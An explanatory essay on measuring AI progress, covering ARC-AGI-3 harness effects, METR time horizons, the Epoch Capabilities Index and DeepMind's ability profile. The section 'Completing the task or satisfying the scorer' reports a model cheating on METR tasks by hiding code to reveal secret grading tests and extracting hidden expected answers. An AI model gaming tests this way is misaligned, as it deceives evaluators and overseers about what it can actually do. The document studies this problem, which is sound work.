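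By September, ARC Prize was reporting two results for Astra, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses the company's own compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of *reasoning effort*, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

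| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which this harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly affected the score. The adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning turned off, so preserved reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gain. How the adapter keeps the game's history probably matters too.

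Live Science reports criticism that the 99.9 per cent depends on proprietary software that rival companies cannot use. This is a good reason to rank companies by the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for judging what Astra can do, since the human players also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. Going by ARC Prize's description, the adapter adds memory but no advice about the games.

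The harness therefore understated much of what the models could do, more for some than for others. A change of harness can't explain the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent, because both scores were measured on the Standard harness. Later models must have been better at playing under the same restrictions, including at deciding what to write down.

### Practice on similar games

Models may have improved on ARC-AGI-3 partly by practising. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public, and it has not explained the model's large gain. The Decoder points out that a company could train a model on many similar puzzles without ever seeing the test games. The foundation anticipated this in its paper and called it domain-specific overfitting.

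Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own unpublished set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with two other models. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought these results were consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on one genre of game.

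Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated weakness. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness more broadly, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only on the public set and gives a single total for the hidden games. Outsiders therefore can't tell which hidden games account for a model's gains. A breakdown by type of rule would help show whether the model had improved mainly on familiar kinds of game.

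Practice on imitation games is unlikely to explain all of Astra's near-perfect score. A model trained on them would still have to apply what it learned to 55 games that its developers had not seen, with rules that mostly differ from those of the public games. The score is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can learn unfamiliar things in general.

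ARC-AGI-3 also does not fully measure efficiency as Chollet defines it. His formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, but the benchmark counts only the actions a model takes during the test. A model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score as one that had never played any, if both made the same moves. Human players bring years of experience too, and nobody knows how to measure the two kinds of preparation on the same scale.

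The cost of computing also doesn't affect the score, though ARC Prize reports it separately. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. People cost about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. An AI system that finishes a game in half as many moves as a person may still cost much more.

OpenAI and ARC Prize drew different conclusions from Astra's result. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize called it "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that Astra was AGI. This was consistent with the foundation's statement at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

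### The goal behind the game

ARC Prize also notes that the games are closed-ended and that the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. A designer wrote each game's winning condition into the program. ARC Prize calls one of the abilities it tests "goal-setting", but the player has to discover the designer's goal, whereas an autotelic agent would choose its own. An easy first level and the move to the next one also help the player confirm what winning involves.

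Hiding the goal makes the test harder to prepare for while keeping the scores easy to compare. The test also gives no credit for anything outside that goal. Some agents on the simulated island spent hours arranging cubes into pictures, and an agent that did the same in ARC-AGI-3 would score zero, however inventive the pictures were.

The human baseline depends on the same condition. ARC Prize paid people to finish games, and it excluded the sessions of a few who rushed through many games and gave up on the harder ones. The baseline therefore comes from people who accepted the task as the designers intended it. ARC Prize is considering how its next benchmark could evaluate open-ended innovation, which may have no winning condition.

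## Time horizons and other single scores for language models

GPT-6 Astra came close to full marks on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the test's release. A benchmark is *saturated* once the best systems score so near the top that it can no longer separate them or measure how much better the next model is. Several groups have therefore tried to place all language models, old and new, on a single scale with no maximum score. The best known is the *time horizon*, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

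### From working time to a score

METR measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It put the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes.

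METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to get the human times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these workers generally get the same instructions as the model and try to finish quickly. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. It then runs the model six times on each task and marks each run as a success or a failure.

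Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, by the research institute Epoch AI, the curve uses the logarithm of that time, so going from one hour to two is the same size of step as going from four hours to eight. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(H/t)))

where t is the human time for the task, H is the 50 per cent horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The term log₂(H/t) is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon. When t equals H, it is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

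Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A one-hour task is two doublings short of the horizon, so the predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 77 per cent.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The same curve gives the 80 per cent horizon, which is 2.31 doublings below 4 hours, or about 48 minutes. The 99 per cent horizon would be 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99 per cent, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a single broken task could distort the result. The 99 per cent horizon probably matters more than the 4-hour horizon to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

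The hours in a time horizon are how long a task takes people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

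A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people can make it much harder for a model or barely harder at all. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability could take a model from 3 to 30 minutes, which would look like rapid progress on METR's graph.

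### The shortage of long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. People had actually been timed on only five of those 31, and the other times were estimates. The new collection changed the scores of models that had not changed themselves:

| Model | Horizon on old tasks (minutes) | Horizon on new tasks (minutes) |
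|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Random variation between runs and new testing software contributed to these changes, but the choice of tasks mattered more than the software. Scores for older models mostly fell and scores for newer models rose, so progress looked faster. Since 2024, horizons had doubled every 109 days on the old tasks, or grown about tenfold a year, and every 89 days on the new tasks, or about 17-fold a year.

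Even 31 long tasks are too few to separate the best models. If all of them took humans eight hours and the slope were 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 20 and one with a 32-hour horizon about 24. A doubling of the score would depend on four tasks, a difference that luck or a few wrong estimates of the human times could easily produce.

The choice of statistical method also matters more when there are so few hard tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent, and those of older models by less. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

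The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual scores. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two testers, every horizon would be off by the same factor of 2.3, which wouldn't affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would affect it, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had caused one by using more skilled people for the harder tasks.

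### Completing the task or satisfying the scorer

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

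METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually applies the first rule, but it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the runs with cheating left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, so the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work.

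The three rules for scoring runs in which the model cheats measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as instructed, while counting it as success measures how often the model can get the scorer to accept its work. Neither measures how often the model could have done the task honestly. Discarding the runs measures this only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could do honestly as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly on tasks it couldn't do, discarding those runs overstates its ability.

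METR's tasks have a purpose that the automatic check represents imperfectly, so a capable enough system can pass the check without achieving the purpose. Chess doesn't have this problem, because a program that finds an odd way to checkmate has still won. The kind of refusal Deutsch imagined makes only low scores ambiguous, but cheating makes high scores ambiguous too. Cheating also requires skill, and an evaluator worried about hacking might count it as a success at a different task.

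Cheating also makes models harder to compare over time. Under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, a newer model can have a shorter time horizon than an older one because it cheats more, even if it is more capable. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the score may depend partly on how firmly the instructions forbid it.

METR fell back on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to decide how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, and concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading systems. The conclusion is reasonable, but METR used the trend to judge a measurement that should have tested it. If a model did jump far ahead, this reasoning would make the jump easier to dismiss.

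METR published a new version of its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested abilities that could speed up AI research. They used much longer tasks than before and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

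Developers train models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in coding and mathematics. The original time-horizon tasks were of the same kind, so the early curve showed progress on the work where it was likely to be fastest. Human graders are harder to fool by exploiting a bug in the test software, but they are slow and may disagree about what makes an evaluation useful.

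### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need human working times. Epoch AI calculates it from models' scores on many existing benchmarks, using an idea from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The curve relating ability to score is the same kind as METR's, but difficulty comes from how models do on the benchmark rather than how long people take to do the tasks. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the published scores.

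No model has to take every benchmark, as long as the benchmarks overlap. Suppose that all slopes are 1, and that an old and a new model have these scores:

| | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 12% | Not tested |
| New model | Not tested | 73% | 27% |

If the old model's ability is set at 0, the easy benchmark's difficulty is also 0, because the old model scored 50 per cent on it. The old model scored 12 per cent on the medium benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 2. The new model scored 73 per cent on the medium benchmark, which puts its ability about 1 unit higher, at 3. It scored 27 per cent on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are about 2 per cent for the old model on the hard benchmark and 95 per cent for the new model on the easy one.

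Epoch AI can keep extending the scale by adding harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate, whereas METR has to find people willing to spend days on a task. But Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning values to reference models, with GPT-5 at 150, so a reader can't tell from a score of 160 what a model can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam mentions a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five more points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon.

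The index also inherits its benchmarks' faults. If developers train on problems that resemble a popular benchmark, the benchmark will look easier or the models abler, depending on which models did it and what else they took. And somebody has to choose the benchmarks, which affects the ranking much as the choice of weights does. (OpenAI has suggested another single measure, the perplexity of its base models, which is a form of training loss, according to *AI #197*, a newsletter by thezvi.)

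### Whether models' scores rise together

The formula describes each model's ability with a single number, so it fits well only if models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on the rest, and psychologists call what the tests share the *general factor*. Researchers look for a general factor in language models by finding the one number per model that best reproduces a table of the models' scores on different tasks.

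In 2023, David Ilić analysed scores from two public leaderboards, the larger covering more than 1,200 models, and found a single factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variation. That same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fitted better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Both studies used models that are now far out of date. Scores were strongly related in both, but the findings differ on how much a single number leaves out.

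A strong general factor is less informative when the models differ greatly in size and training. Among children aged three to ten, height, vocabulary and arithmetic rise together because all three increase with age. A single score would describe the whole group quite well but would be a poor way to decide which of two ten-year-olds is better at arithmetic. Similarly, a single score can track language models from one year to the next and still be little help in choosing between two released in the same month.

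Correlation also doesn't mean that a model is equally good at everything. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 4-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only 2.4 minutes in a domain where horizons are a hundredth as long. Both horizons could double at the same rate for years, and so correlate almost perfectly, while the software horizon stayed a hundred times longer than the other.

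The evidence supports using a single score to track the direction and rough speed of progress on the kinds of task that researchers already test, but not to infer a model's level of ability on a new task.

### A profile across ten abilities

Burnell later joined Google DeepMind, which has proposed reporting several abilities separately. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) lists ten abilities drawn from psychology and neuroscience: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing how one's own thinking is going), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

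An evaluator would give the system and a representative sample of adults the same range of held-out tasks for each ability, then work out where the system falls in the range of human scores. A model might do better than 95 per cent of people at reasoning but only 20 per cent at learning. An average would put this model level with one that was middling at both, although the two would fail at different jobs.

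A profile of ten ability scores avoids having to decide how much weight to give reasoning relative to learning. But it ranks two models only if one is at least as good as the other on all ten abilities. Each score also still involves weights, because it combines tasks that somebody picked. If memory tests mostly involved recalling text, for example, they would favour language models over a robot that remembers where it left things.

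DeepMind couldn't yet fill in much of the profile when it published the framework. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five of the ten abilities for which it thought tests were most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Bieger and colleagues had considered learning the thing to measure.

Comparing systems with people makes the results easy to understand, but once a model beats everyone in the sample, the comparison can't show further improvement. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that human ability is itself specialised, and that people seem general to themselves because they don't notice the tasks they can't do. Even Magnus Carlsen, they point out, is bad at chess by the standard of computers. They add that any definition of AGI based on what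 a system can already do will need an endless supply of benchmarks, and they propose measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has replied to this kind of argument that human brains are general in that they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His reply doesn't help much with measurement, because every real test limits all three.

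### Benchmark gains and real work

In early 2025, METR ran a controlled experiment in which sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards still thought it had made them 20 per cent faster. One of the models they used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour.

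The two results are compatible. METR's contractors start without knowing the code, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than to those of the programmers in the trial, who already knew it well. The time horizon also measures a model working alone until it passes an automatic check. In the trial, people had to explain what they wanted, read the model's output and fix it until it met the project's standards. METR has found that models do substantially worse when a person judges their work as a whole than when a program tests it.

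The trial is now out of date, since by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about 12 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the results leaned towards a speed-up. But because AI had improved, many programmers no longer wanted to do even some of their tasks without it, which made the control group hard to recruit and the sample less representative.

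More recently, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. A high ECI score is therefore not enough for this job, though a pass mark doesn't measure how far the models fell short or how quickly they are approaching the standard.

Naam used figures that AI companies have published about their own research to estimate the length of task that models completed 80 per cent of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates made by converting ECI scores to METR horizons were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the gap between the two estimates for OpenAI widened between June and October 2026.

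Part of the gap arises because the two figures are based on how long tasks take different groups of people. Naam notes that an expert may do a task up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR relies on, which would still leave a factor of three or four. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. But because staff choose which tasks to hand over, they may give a better model trickier work of the same length. The success rate can then stay level even as the models improve, as it can for an autotelic agent that moves on to harder goals. The figures are good evidence that benchmark hours don't translate directly into hours of real research, but weaker evidence of how fast models are improving at that research.

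Evidence from Anthropic points the other way. METR found that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That estimate deserves little weight, because the programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up. Outsiders can't check much of the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

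### Checking forecasts against a single score

Despite these faults, a single score has one advantage over a long list of results, because people can forecast it and later find out whether they were wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted what the longest 50 per cent horizon would be at the end of the year. The best measured model then had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra chose 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40.

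Less than two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) said that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she expected in a year had happened within weeks. She didn't take the exact figure literally, because the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The miss was still clear enough to change her mind, and she could have avoided doing so more easily if the evidence had been a page of unrelated benchmark results.

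The long-term trend in time horizons has also been a better guide to later performance than GPT-3's early arithmetic results were. One likely reason is that a time horizon combines results from more than a hundred tasks, which models become able to do at different times, so the overall score rises fairly smoothly. Like training loss, it doesn't show when a model will be able to do any particular task.

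Cotra's median forecast was above 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's tasks could measure reliably. Checking it requires longer tasks, but new tasks change the scale. In January, the new collection of tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55 per cent, and a change of that size would turn 24 hours into 37. That is still within the range Cotra gave, so her forecast could hold despite the change, but the change could decide a bet on whether the horizon would pass 30 hours.
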